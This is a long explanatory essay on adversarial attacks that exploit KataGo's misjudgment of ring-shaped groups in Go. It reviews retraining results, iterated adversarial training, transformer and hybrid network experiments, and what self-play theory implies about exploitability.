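One commenter strengthened the argument by describing natural concepts as attractors. On this view, a learner that gets close to the concept of a tree will end up with that concept rather than a slightly different one. KataGo instead seems to have learned something that agrees with liberties in almost every normal game, yet differs enough for much weaker players to exploit. The commenter also rejected the defence that natural concepts exist but are hard to find, arguing that there is little reason to call a concept natural if a distorted version is just as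 easy to find.

One possible reply draws on Wu's two concepts. Both are simple, and ordinary games contain very little data that could distinguish them, so a network may learn whichever is slightly easier for it. On this account, the concepts that learners converge on depend on the learners' design and experience as well as on the subject. Other engines trained separately from KataGo misjudge rings in the same way, which fits this account well. The engines converged on a concept, but it differs from the one people use.

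Other commenters thought the hypothesis survived. One said that KataGo had almost learned the natural concept, but not robustly, and later became less sure. Another saw the attack as evidence for natural abstractions because the adversary had found a regular pattern in KataGo's mistakes. People could describe the attack in terms of surrounded groups and capturing races, and then use it themselves. The explainer's author noted that the adversary might instead have won through a series of slightly odd moves in which no person could recognise a strategy.

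The argument against the hypothesis is weaker if KataGo never needed to learn literal liberties. The game's code already handles captures, and good play depends more on fighting liberties, which have no exact definition. But KataGo is wrong by either measure, because a ring that is about to die also has few fighting liberties. Its failure is evidence against the claim that learners converge on the right concept whatever their training data. It provides little evidence either way on the more modest claim that they converge when their training data includes cases that distinguish the right concept from the alternatives.

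### One fault at two levels

In a conference talk on their paper, Wang and colleagues said that Go engines "don't understand cyclic shapes" and treat them as invulnerable. The paper reports Wu's explanation that the network counts the same liberties repeatedly. The two accounts are compatible because the talk describes which positions the engines misjudge, while Wu proposes a calculation that would cause the misjudgment.

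If he is right, an incomplete concept of group life and a misgeneralized counting rule are the same fault when it comes to closing the ring, but the two descriptions still predict different mistakes elsewhere. Double counting should make rings look too safe and leave other shapes unaffected. KataGo's known errors are more varied. The two-headed dragon is a living ring that a common shortcut about eyes treats as dead, which is the opposite mistake. Partway through its training, the adversary beat a KataGo that played without search by capturing large groups that mostly were not rings. Earlier still, it beat older versions of the network in ways that suggested trouble with liberties in a variety of positions. Leela Zero, which receives no liberty counts as input, sometimes fails to detect that the opponent can capture a large group on the next move.

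Wu's later comments describe a broader problem than a single miscalculation. Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the follow-up study by Tseng and colleagues, he lists some of the ways fights around rings can differ. The ring may have a large eye, a small one or none. The stones inside may be alive, dead or unsettled, and the ring may be racing against a group outside, making eyes of its own, or both. Ordinary capturing races vary just as much, but self-play provides plenty of practice with those. Wu believes too little of what the network learns from them carries over to rings, which leaves many separate flaws. An adversary needs only one or two of these, so its choice of attack is weak evidence of how many other flaws exist.

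A double count is still the best available explanation of why KataGo's evaluation changes when a ring closes and nothing else important changes. But even a network that counted perfectly would have to learn what the count means in each kind of fight. Wu's long list of cases suggests that KataGo had not learned this for rings, and to that extent it has a capability gap that correcting the count alone would not close.

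## Evidence from retraining on the missing positions

If self-play failed only because it almost never produced rings in danger of capture, adding such positions to KataGo's training should fix the fault without changing the network's design or training targets. Wu began adding them in December 2022, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues later tried a more intensive version. Both rounds of retraining worked against the attacks they were based on, but new adversaries then beat the retrained networks, mostly by capturing rings again.

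### How rare the positions were

Wu estimates that endangered large rings occur in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked was trained on 57 million games, so a rate just under that limit would have produced some 57,000 games with an endangered ring. Rarity explains the failure only if the real number was far lower, or if the network learns very little from each example.

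The first results of the retraining suggest that the number was far lower. In early 2023, Wu commented under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that a few tenths of a per cent of self-play games now started with a ring already on the board. Within two months, the predictions of the policy and value heads had changed dramatically in many ring positions, and they were still improving with each new network. Wu took this as further evidence that rings had previously been much rarer than a few tenths of a per cent. If nearly 0.1 per cent of games had already contained rings, the extra games would have made them only a few times more common, which seems too little to cause such a sudden change.

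The inference is rough, because a game that starts in the middle of a ring fight probably teaches the network more about rings than a game in which one happens to form. But the speed of the change shows that the network could learn to evaluate many of these positions once its training games included them.

### KataGo's repair and the attacks that followed

KataGo already started some self-play games from unusual positions before ring positions were added to its training. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, about 14 per cent of its self-play games start from positions that rarely arise in normal play, including some from the Flying Dagger opening. At first, only 0.08 per cent of all games started from hand-written ring positions based on the adversary's strategy. That share grew to a few tenths of a per cent as people playing online found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged.

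FAR AI reports that by May 2023, after five months of this training, KataGo's network beat the original adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games without search. The 2022 network had lost every such game. When the retrained network used search, the original adversary won none of 50 games.

Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the retrained network. After another 168 million steps, the adversary won 188 of 400 games against a victim with 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 against one with 100,000. It still captured rings, but now built them near the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

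Tseng and colleagues trained a "continuous adversary" against each later KataGo network as it came out. It won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network with 4,096 visits, and built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. The team suspects that KataGo's training had left fewer weaknesses, so the adversary needed a more precise attack.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from this adversary's games to KataGo's training. The adversary's win rate dropped much faster than the original adversary's had after the first repair, which took several hundred million training steps to have a large effect. By May, this adversary was winning only 3 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. The team then fine-tuned the "big adversary", named for its larger, oblong rings. It beat the May 2024 network in most games, even at 65,536 visits.

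| KataGo network | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | Original | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Original | No search | 6% | 9% |
| May 2023 | Original, fine-tuned | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| May 2023 | Original, fine-tuned | 100,000 | 17.5% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
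| December 2023 | Continuous | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Continuous | 4,096 | 3% | 11% |
| May 2024 | Big | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Big | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The compute shares include the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from. Fine-tuning the big adversary took 293 processor-days, or 0.7 per cent of the compute used to train the network it beat. The team stopped the run because games against a victim with many visits take a lot of compute. The adversary's win rate was still rising, so such an attack could probably succeed more than 56 per cent of the time.

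Retraining made search more effective. The 2022 network lost 72 per cent of games with ten million visits, whereas the December 2023 network, with 65,536 visits, lost 27 per cent to the continuous adversary. However, the big adversary also beat KataGo networks released before its training began. It won 35 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the continuous adversary, which had trained against that network's immediate predecessors. The December network's weakness with large rings was therefore worse than the continuous adversary's results suggested. An adversary's win rate gives only a lower limit on how vulnerable a network is.

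### People against the retrained networks

Pelrine also beat the December 2023 network without computer help during play. He copied the continuous adversary's strategy and needed more than 20 attempts to win against a victim with 512 visits. *Positional adversarial training* describes the game he won, in which KataGo had its last chance to save the ring just as Pelrine was threatening to cut off a line of stones attached to it.

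KataGo could have connected the line to the ring, but the whole group would then have died. It apparently detected this danger, because it played elsewhere and let Pelrine capture the line. It could still have saved the ring and kept a considerable lead by capturing some of the stones inside, but it played elsewhere again and lost the ring. KataGo makes the same mistake at the critical move with 4,096 visits. The retrained network could therefore detect one threat to a ring and miss another in the same fight.

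The big adversary's strategy was easier to copy. Pelrine won on his third attempt, although KataGo had 4,096 visits this time. He aimed for a large ring with an eye, and gave his own surrounding groups many liberties so that KataGo would have to detect the danger early. On move 142, KataGo made an eye for the ring while valuable points remained elsewhere, and the team thought this odd move might mean it had detected the danger. It still let Pelrine surround the ring. Its last chance came at move 232, when it could have forced a seki between the ring and one of the surrounding groups.

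These wins show that KataGo's repair left weaknesses that a person could exploit without querying its network. The repair also seems to have worked better against one kind of ring, which required a carefully prepared diversion, than against another, which mostly had to be large.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's ring games were a tiny part of its training, and people had to find or write the starting positions. Tseng and colleagues used a more intensive method, training the victim in games against the adversary itself. They started with the June 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained the victim until its win rate against the latest adversary levelled off, then froze it and trained the adversary to beat it.

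During the victim's training, 18 per cent of its games were against the frozen adversary, and the rest were ordinary self-play to preserve its general strength. The network learns from both players' moves in self-play but only from the victim's moves in games against the adversary, so the adversary games supplied about 10 per cent of its data on moves. The share of games against a ring-building opponent was still dozens of times higher than the share of ring games in KataGo's official training.

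Defence turned out to be much cheaper than attack. Training the nine victims took 282 processor-days, about 1.3 per cent of the cost of the network they started from. The nine adversaries took 5,114. Each adversary still captured rings, but the details of the fight changed:

| Round | Victim's training, processor-days | Adversary's training, processor-days | The new adversary's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
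| 1 | 61 | 238 | A small living group inside a ring that has an eye |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | A very large group inside the ring |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | A smaller ring, nearer the centre, with less consistent shapes |
| 4–6 | 58 | 2,361 | A small inner group at the edge of the adversary's own territory, which the victim enters and cuts off |
| 7–8 | 52 | 799 | An inner group that involves one or more kos |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | A diamond of four stones inside a square ring |

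With 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95 per cent of games against the adversary it was training on. It also generally beat the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round. Yet the victims rarely reached 100 per cent, even though the adversaries play badly outside the trap. In the first round, the victim's win rate levelled off after 14 processor-days, and another 47 did not eliminate the remaining losses.

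The final victim had never trained against the ninth adversary, and lost to it in 59 per cent of games when searching with 4,096 visits and 42 per cent with 65,536. The adversary had trained only against victims using up to 512 visits, so its strategy carried over to much heavier search. Its training, including all the earlier rounds, took 26 per cent of the compute used to train the final victim.

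The ninth adversary descended from ones the victim had learned to beat, so the result could have depended on that history. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained another adversary separately. They started from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had discovered rings, and gave it access only to the final victim. It still learned to capture rings, and won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits after training with 5 per cent of the victim's compute.

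The "atari adversary" is named for leaving many of its own stones in atari, meaning the victim could capture them on the next move. *Iterated adversarial training* describes how it exploits bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap of two empty points. The connection is normally secure, because if the opponent plays one of those points, the owner can play the other. The adversary gets the victim to build a ring with such joints and threatens to split them. Each time the victim connects, the ring loses liberties, and after the last connection the adversary captures the whole ring. The victim could have saved it by capturing one of the stones in atari.

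This attack almost stopped working with more search, winning only 4 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. The win rate of a "stalling adversary", which started from the finished cyclic adversary, similarly fell from 91 per cent at 512 visits to 5 per cent at 4,096. This adversary passes during its first few moves. When it plays Black, the victim could pass in reply and win through komi, but KataGo's default conservativePass setting prevents this. Turning the setting off defeats the adversary. Its other moves still lead to a ring capture. The team thinks that training with the setting off would just have produced a different adversary.

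The final victim is still vulnerable at 65,536 visits, where the ninth adversary wins 42 per cent of games. The two weaker adversaries, which won 4 and 5 per cent, may not have reached their limit, since the original adversary made little progress for several hundred processor-days before suddenly finding a strategy that worked against heavy search.

The results of adversary training also depend on where the training starts. When Tseng and colleagues started an adversary from the victim's own network, the adversary's win rate did not change for 50 million steps. Adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against victims with 16 or more visits, but the ninth adversary beat those victims. The team guesses that the earlier adversaries had become stuck refining the first attack that partly worked.

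The nine rounds barely weakened the victim's ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, its estimated rating was 5,017, 107 points below the original network's and still far above any human's. A general loss of strength therefore cannot explain why it kept losing rings.

### An attack without a ring

The December 2023 network also had a weakness unrelated to rings. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary from the same early starting point as the atari adversary, and it learned what they call the gift attack. The adversary won 91 per cent of games against the network at 512 visits, although the network is already superhuman at about 64 visits. Training the adversary took 6 per cent of the compute used to train the network.

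In a typical case, the victim has one stone inside the space of an adversary group that is about to die. The victim needlessly adds a second stone beside it, and the adversary captures both with a single stone. The victim would normally recapture that stone at once, but this would restore the board as it was before the victim added the second stone, and the match rules forbid repeating any earlier board position (positional superko). The adversary can use the delay to complete a second eye, which saves its group.

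In one game on the project's website, the victim estimated its chance of winning at 98 per cent by move 24. It offered its first gift at move 206, but accepting it did not help the adversary. Another gift at move 344 let the adversary save a group at the top of the board. The victim still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

During training, the adversary also learned to prolong games, and many reached the 900-move limit, at which point the code scored the unfinished board. The team worried that the adversary might be stalling in positions that scored well but would lose if play continued. They counted games that reached the limit as losses for the adversary, and later increased the penalty until it stopped stalling. The finished attack therefore does not depend on reaching the move limit.

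In a 2024 comment on the team's results, Wu attributed the gift attack to a blind spot that the policy and value heads share. The blind spot is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than in the cyclic attack, where the danger lies too far ahead for the search. The shape occurs fairly often in real games, but usually after a different order of moves, in which case the superko rule does not apply and the shape is harmless. The choice of superko rule makes no difference in well over 99.9 per cent of positions. Wu's best guess is that the network has learned to treat the shape as harmless everywhere and has not learned the rare exception.

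Wu checked this by changing the superko rule, which the network receives as an input. Under situational superko, a repeated board is illegal only if the same player is to move as before. The recapture would be legal under this rule, because the victim was to move before the gift and the adversary would be to move after the recapture. The network should therefore evaluate the same board differently under the two rules, but Wu found that its predictions for these positions stayed the same.

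This is a clear case of misgeneralized evaluation. Training includes many examples of the shape, almost all of them harmless, and the network treats the exception as harmless too. KataGo's input marks any move that superko currently forbids, but the recapture becomes illegal only after the victim has made the mistake of offering the stones and the adversary has captured them.

The gift attack shows that KataGo has a serious weakness besides miscounting liberties or eyes around a ring. This weakness is narrower than the cyclic one. It depends on a detail of the rules, although KataGo trained under that rule and the gift would not help the victim under any other. The attack's win rate also falls sharply beyond about 1,000 visits. Pelrine copied the attack against a victim with one visit but failed at 256 and 512. He suspects that the victim has to search the local position enough to offer the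 gift but not enough to find what follows.

The repair worked quickly here too. After Wu added positions from the gift adversary's games to KataGo's training, the adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions, so the weakness was not new. But the adversary had specialised in leading one particular network into those positions, so it won no games against the June 2022 network, even when that network had only four visits.

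### Particular cases or a general concept

Tseng and colleagues lean towards reading the retraining results as evidence that KataGo memorises kinds of ring fight and never learns the concept that connects them. They point out that a person would find the variants about equally easy to defend against, and that an amateur who took over at the right moment could save nearly every game. A player can defeat most of the cyclic attacks in the same way, by capturing the stones inside the ring, which have few liberties, before the opponent captures the ring.

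In his 2024 comment, Wu puts more weight on the variety of ring fights. Besides the ring's eyes, the stones inside it and the groups it is racing, he lists its size, how tightly it is connected, and liberties that depend on a ko or a preparatory move. One ring may also contain another.

Ordinary capturing races are so varied that professionals who have studied them all their lives still find many difficult. Wu expects the network to misjudge even some ring fights that people consider simple, because too little of its training on ordinary races carries over to rings.

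Wu considers the coverage thin even after nine rounds. The victim played many games against rings, but each round's games came from one adversary that had settled on a narrow range of shapes. KataGo's official training used more varied positions but far fewer games. Neither experiment gave the network both variety and a large number of examples, so neither can show what would happen with both.

Tseng and colleagues report a result that bears on whether training on some kinds of ring improves a network's judgment of kinds it has not seen. In their iterated experiment, each of the first four victims was better than the last at beating the continuous adversary, which none of them had trained against. Later victims did not improve further. The continuous adversary had trained to exploit different networks, so some of the change could come from the victims' style of play. Still, the steady rise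 over four rounds suggests that the victims learned something that applies beyond the shapes they had practised, though the later plateau suggests that more rounds of the same kind would not have been enough.

Results in the other direction are less encouraging. The ninth adversary had never trained against KataGo's official retrained networks, yet it won 66 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 256 visits and 36 per cent at 4,096. That network and the final victim learned about rings from different games and by different methods, but the same attack worked against both. If each had missed a few random kinds of ring, an attack on one would be unlikely to work so well on the other. The two networks seem to share a weakness, either because both sets of training games left out similar positions or because such networks do not readily learn some things from those games.

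The compute needed for the attacks is also consistent with partial learning. The atari adversary needed about 500 processor-days, including its early training, to win more than 60 per cent of games against the final victim at 256 visits. This was less than the original adversary had needed to learn to exploit the network before retraining. But the atari adversary then stalled at high visits, where the original had improved rapidly. Nine rounds of training had not made it harder to find positions that the network misjudged after a modest search, but they seem to have helped a longer search correct many of those errors.

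Neither reading fully explains the results. If the network had learned only isolated cases, the first four victims should not have improved against an unfamiliar adversary. But the variety of ring fights does not fully explain the failures either, because many of the differences Wu lists affect the exact outcome of a fight more than the basic need to defend. The defence is simple, but the network must use it only when necessary, because an unnecessary defensive move loses points in ordinary games and self-play trains the network to avoid such moves. Learning to judge exactly when a ring is safe requires the varied experience that Wu describes.

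These results favour misgeneralized evaluation as the explanation for each particular failure. KataGo quickly corrected its errors in familiar positions while its training target, winning under the rules, stayed the same, but it kept making errors in less familiar ones. New errors appeared after each repair, so a single bad rule that training could replace is not enough to explain them. KataGo also had a broader capability gap, because it still lacked a dependable concept of when a ring is alive. A cleaner experiment would keep the number of ring games fixed, vary the number of kinds of ring, and test the network on kinds it had never seen. If variety is what matters, errors on the unseen kinds should fall steadily as the number of kinds in training increases.

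### KataGo's networks since May 2024

In the interview Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu said KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still called the underlying research problem unsolved. Adding examples by hand mostly works, he said, but he expects a large enough ring with the right combination of complications to defeat the network. He added that people can often grasp the idea after a few examples, whereas networks seem to need enough examples of each variation.

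Nobody appears to have published an adversary trained against a KataGo network newer than the one from May 2024. KataGo began releasing stronger networks with a larger design that same month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack them because their modified software needed further work to run them. The 56 per cent win rate at 65,536 visits is therefore the latest direct measurement of how KataGo's official networks perform against an adversary trained to beat them.

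KataGo's release notes give no sign of a new remedy. Rings and adversarial training do not appear in *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), the notes for version 1.16.5, or in the notes for the five versions before it, which go back to April 2025. However, the notes mostly describe the engine's code, and the networks are released separately, so the training positions could have changed without appearing in the notes.

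One feature added in October 2025 addresses blind spots in general. If a user steps through a line of play and KataGo finds a good move it had missed, an optional memory makes the search much more likely to find that move when the user returns to an earlier position. This could help someone studying a ring fight after a game. It would help KataGo less during a game, when nobody is there to lead the search to the critical position.

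The notes for May 2026 also announced experimental support for training transformers. By early August, KataGo had released transformer networks for general use, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that they gave the Go analysis service stronger results with "fewer misreads in complicated fights". This describes ordinary analysis, not a test against an opponent looking for weaknesses. The networks retrained in 2023 and 2024 also improved on the positions they were known to misjudge, but new adversaries still won many games against each of them.

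## Evidence from a different network design and from self-play theory

The engines known to misjudge rings by 2023 all combined convolutional networks with self-play. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes an engine that kept self-play but replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, and it also lost to the cyclic attack. This is evidence against convolution as the cause, but it does not establish that self-play is the cause.

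### Convolution and attention

A convolutional layer applies the same small block of weights, called a kernel, at every point of the board. With a 3×3 kernel, the output at point p is

y(p) = Σ w(d) x(p + d)

where x holds the layer's inputs and d runs over nine offsets, for p itself and its eight neighbours. At one point per layer, information needs 18 layers to cross a 19×19 board.

A transformer represents the board as a list of vectors called tokens. A vision transformer, the version designed for images, makes each token from a small patch of the picture, and a Go network can use one token per point. Leaving out a scaling constant, each layer computes

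y(i) = Σ a(i, j) v(j), with a(i, j) proportional to exp(q(i) · k(j))

Here j runs over all the tokens, and the network computes the vectors q, k and v from the tokens' contents. The weights a(i, j) add up to 1 for each i. This operation is called attention. Because the sum covers the whole board, information about a stone in one corner can reach the opposite corner in a single layer.

If the short reach of convolution caused the errors on rings, a transformer should avoid them. But even with direct access to distant points, a transformer must still work out which stones belong to the same group. Two black stones ten points apart may be part of one winding chain or of two separate ones, depending on the stones between them. A transformer could identify the chains in few layers by joining short stretches into longer ones, but training might instead produce a shortcut that fails on rings, such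 as the repeated counting of liberties that Wu suspects in convolutional networks.

### A transformer trained on its own games

Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained a 16-layer vision transformer with a recipe close to KataGo's. Training took 563 GPU-days, under 3 per cent of their estimate for the 2022 KataGo network. The engine learned only from its own games, whereas earlier Go transformers had learned from games played by people or by convolutional engines, and could have copied an error from those engines.

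To gauge the transformer's strength, the team compared it with KataGo, ran it on the Go server KGS and arranged three games against professionals, of which it won two. They estimated that with 32,768 visits it plays at about the level of the top humans, which *Adversarial policies in Go* calls "just shy of superhuman performance". The 2022 KataGo network reaches that level with roughly 64 to 128 visits. The transformer's own evaluations were therefore much poorer, and it made up the difference with a great deal of search.

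The team then fine-tuned the original cyclic adversary against the new engine. Even though the engine used 65,536 visits, the adversary won 78 per cent of games. It still captured rings, but tended to build small groups inside them and fill most of the board. A human expert was able to copy the strategy.

The original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5 per cent of games against the transformer at 512 visits, about as often as it beat ELF OpenGo. A program this weak could not win even that often through ordinary play, so the transformer, like ELF OpenGo, must share some of KataGo's errors.

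The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11×11, whereas the original adversary beat KataGo only on boards of 12×12 or larger. This shows that a network can misjudge even a fairly short ring when every layer can draw on the whole board. It does not show that the transformer is worse than KataGo, because the transformer was tested on evaluations and KataGo on complete games.

The experiment refutes the claim that only convolutional networks have this fault. It leaves open whether convolution makes the fault worse, or whether the two designs fail for partly different reasons. The transformer was also far less developed than KataGo, and less developed networks misevaluate many things. Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, might evaluate rings correctly.

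### Larger kernels and a hybrid network

An earlier trial with larger convolution kernels was inconclusive. A 5×5 kernel moves information two points per layer, so the network needs half as many layers to carry it round a ring. One commenter on the team's work doubted this would help, except perhaps by forcing the adversary to build rings that were larger or harder to find. KataGo's 40-block network already has enough layers to pass information round a 20-stone ring several times, so distance was not an obvious limit. The team expected a clearer result from a transformer trained from scratch on new self-play games.

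Ju, Wu and colleagues at Academia Sinica in Taiwan made a less drastic change. Their paper *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, first posted in 2024, compares a ten-block convolutional network with a hybrid in which three of the ten blocks are transformer blocks. Both networks learned from a million games between strong players on the Go server Tygem, rather than from self-play.

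The test used 24 published games between the cyclic adversary and KataGo. Each network took over these games at a point where the ring was already on the board. It played the adversary 30 times from each of the 24 positions, for a total of 720 games per network. The convolutional network lost 70.4 per cent of its games and the hybrid lost 23.9 per cent.

Ju and colleagues also measured how well each network predicted the final owner of the stones, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid. Always predicting 0, which favors neither side, would give an error of 1. The convolutional network's predictions were therefore confidently wrong, while the hybrid's were about as good on average as always predicting 0. The hybrid's average may combine some accurate predictions with some very bad ones.

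The hybrid's lower loss rate of 23.9 per cent also came from games against an adversary that had not trained against it. Fine-tuning raised the adversary's win rate against the transformer engine from 2.5 to 78 per cent, even though the engine searched 128 times as much in the later games. An adversary trained against the hybrid would probably win much more often.

| Network | Design | Training games | Adversary and conditions | Games lost |
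|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Convolutional | Self-play | Original, 4,096 visits | 97.3% |
| Transformer engine | Transformer | Self-play | Original, 512 visits | 2.5% |
| Transformer engine | Transformer | Self-play | Fine-tuned, 65,536 visits | 78% |
| Ten-block network | Convolutional | Human games | Original, ring already built | 70.4% |
| Hybrid network | Mixed | Human games | Original, ring already built | 23.9% |

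The ten-block convolutional network is better evidence about self-play than about convolution. It was trained without self-play, yet it made the same kind of error. Endangered large rings are presumably rare in human games too, so a shortage of examples could explain the failure in both cases. The network was fairly weak, winning 53.6 per cent of games against four small KataGo networks, and may have lost some ring fights for that reason. But general weakness does not obviously explain why it predicted so confidently that it would keep stones it was about to lose.

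### KataGo's change to transformers

In 2024, evidence suggested that transformers were worse at Go than convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues found that their transformer trained more slowly than a convolutional network and was weaker for the same amount of computation. Ju and colleagues trained small networks by self-play on a 9×9 board. Against a set of KataGo networks, their pure transformer won 39.9 per cent of games and their convolutional network won 54.6 per cent.

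KataGo has since released transformer networks, on 29 July 2026, which its developers describe as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier ones. Its main self-play run began switching to them in late August. According to a September update, the new networks are probably still weaker than they should be because of training problems that the developers are trying to fix.

These networks would allow a better test than the 2024 engine, because nobody could attribute their losses to general weakness. A loss to a newly trained cyclic adversary would confirm that the fault persists despite the change of design. A good result would be harder to interpret, because KataGo has included ring positions in its training since December 2022, and until August its self-play games came from convolutional networks. To credit the transformer, researchers would need to compare it with a convolutional network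 trained on the same games. KataGo's announcements give the new networks' general strength but no results on ring positions.

### Convergence in theory and in practice

Game theory offers a standard for what self-play should achieve. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Let u(π′, π) be the average result of strategy π′ against π, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, with each side playing Black half the time. Then

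exploitability(π) = the largest value of u(π′, π) over all strategies π′

Exploitability ranges from 0, for an equilibrium strategy, to 1. Nobody can search every strategy in Go, but any opponent's results against an engine give a lower limit on its exploitability. The cyclic adversary won 97.3 per cent of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least about 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946.

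*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information, where nothing is hidden from either player. Go is such a game, so the engines' losses to weak opponents might seem to contradict this theorem.

The conditions behind such a guarantee are much easier to meet in a small game. If a program stores a separate value for every position and keeps revisiting all of them, it learns the correct values at the end of the game, then one move earlier, and so on back to the empty board. Eventually it can pick the best move in every position, including those that arise only after terrible play.

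KataGo cannot do this, because Go has far too many positions and self-play visits only a tiny share of them. An unexploitable strategy must also answer bad moves correctly, including the moves the cyclic adversary plays when it gives away most of the board.

In other games, self-play can fail for a different reason. If a program always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, a new version trained to beat it will play paper. The next will play scissors, and the one after that will play rock again. Each version beats the last, but the series never becomes harder to exploit. The only strategy that can't be exploited is to choose among the three options at random with equal probability.

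*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives rock-paper-scissors as the classic example of a non-transitive game. Go is also non-transitive, as the adversary's losses to novices show, but for a different reason. In rock-paper-scissors, the players choose at the same moment, so any predictable choice can be beaten. Go players take turns and see the whole board, so every position has at least one best move. A perfect Go player could not be exploited even if it never randomized, so cycles in Go occur only among players that make mistakes.

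In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang mentioned that some multi-agent researchers consider it textbook knowledge that naive self-play produces exploitable strategies. However, *Reinforcement Learning* describes this failure as a problem for games with hidden information, such as poker, and for games in which the players' interests are not strictly opposed. Go is neither kind of game, so the explanation there has to lie in the limits of the network and of its experience.

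### Cycles among strong players

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) states explicitly that practical self-play assumes a game is approximately transitive. In such a game, a program that learns to beat its latest version will become stronger in general, but if the game has strong cycles, it is unclear which opponents the program should learn to beat.

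Go had seemed transitive, at least among strong players. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) group it with chess and StarCraft II in a class they call Games of Skill. They picture such a game as a spinning top, where height represents skill and the width at each height represents how much room there is for cycles among strategies of similar skill. The top is wide in the middle and narrows towards the upper end because near-perfect players have few ways left to beat one another in cycles. They also show that games with many moves contain enormously long cycles, so it is not surprising that Go contains a cycle.

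The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the novice, and the novice beats the adversary. This cycle spans a surprisingly wide range of skill. If we sorted all Go players into levels so that everyone at a higher level beat everyone at a lower one, these three would have to share a level, which would put a beginner on the same level as an engine that beats every professional who plays ordinary Go.

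The spinning-top picture can still be consistent with this in at least two ways. KataGo may be much further from perfect play than its results against people suggest, since the best humans may also be far from perfect. It would then still be in the wide part of the top. Alternatively, cycles may be rare among strong players but still findable by a program that spends thousands of processor-days looking for one. In either case, a long record of beating strong opponents does not rule out a weakness that a weak opponent could exploit.

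The KataGo project rates each network through games against a variety of other KataGo networks, partly to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. It warns that the ratings may be slightly inflated because only KataGo networks take part. If all of them misevaluate ring-shaped groups and none plays to exploit the error, their results can look transitive even though the weakness remains.

### Is self-play the remaining cause?

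After excluding convolution, Tseng and colleagues call self-play "a likely remaining candidate". They reason that an engine that only plays equally strong opponents that evaluate positions the same way has little incentive to explore, and can settle into a local equilibrium. If both copies evaluate a ring as safe, neither will spend a hundred moves trying to capture it, so neither will learn that it was in danger. Elsewhere in the paper, they conclude more broadly that the cause is either AlphaZero-style training or deep learning in general.

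The broader conclusion is better supported. The transformer experiment changed the network but kept the same training method, so it could not test that method's effect. Nobody has tested the attack on a strong engine trained another way. The closest test is the ten-block network trained on human games, whose errors suggest that a network can develop the fault without self-play.

KataGo's retraining also suggests a narrower problem with self-play. When some of its self-play games began with a ring on the board, the network corrected many of its errors while still playing against itself. A copy of the engine is therefore an adequate opponent for learning about a ring fight that has already started, but two copies seem unable to start enough of these fights, in enough variety, on their own.

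The causes may also act together. In his comment, Tony Wang treated the convolution problem Wu described as a possible contributor alongside the general failings of self-play. A weak architecture could make those failings worse. If a network cannot easily represent the general rule for rings, retraining may improve its judgment of one kind of ring while worsening its judgment of another. An adversary could then move from exploit to exploit and eventually return to the first. The commenter who doubted that larger kernels would help suggested that they might only lengthen this cycle, because the error could then occur in more places.

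The nine rounds of adversarial training partly test whether the exploits form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. Victims and adversaries could both usually beat their opponents from every previous round, whereas in a cycle a later victim should start losing to an early adversary, or a later adversary to an early victim. The victims still had games from those rounds in their training data, but the adversaries did not, and their new attacks still worked on old victims. This looks more like a gap that all the victims share than like a cycle, although nine rounds may be too few to reveal a long one.

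### Training against a wider range of opponents

Population training uses a collection of opponents instead of a single one. In policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* proposes trying, researchers keep every strategy trained so far and play them all against one another. They use the results to calculate an equilibrium mixture, which chooses among the strategies with probabilities set so that no single strategy in the collection can beat it on average. They then train a new strategy to beat that mixture, add the new strategy to the collection and repeat the process.

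In Go, training a strategy to beat a fixed mixture would be much like training the cyclic adversary. The method could therefore discover ring attacks without anyone describing them, and later strategies would have to cope with them. The nine rounds of adversarial training were a restricted form of this, in which the victim faced one adversary at a time and each adversary was trained starting from the previous one. A broader population could include attackers that started from different points and learned different attacks.

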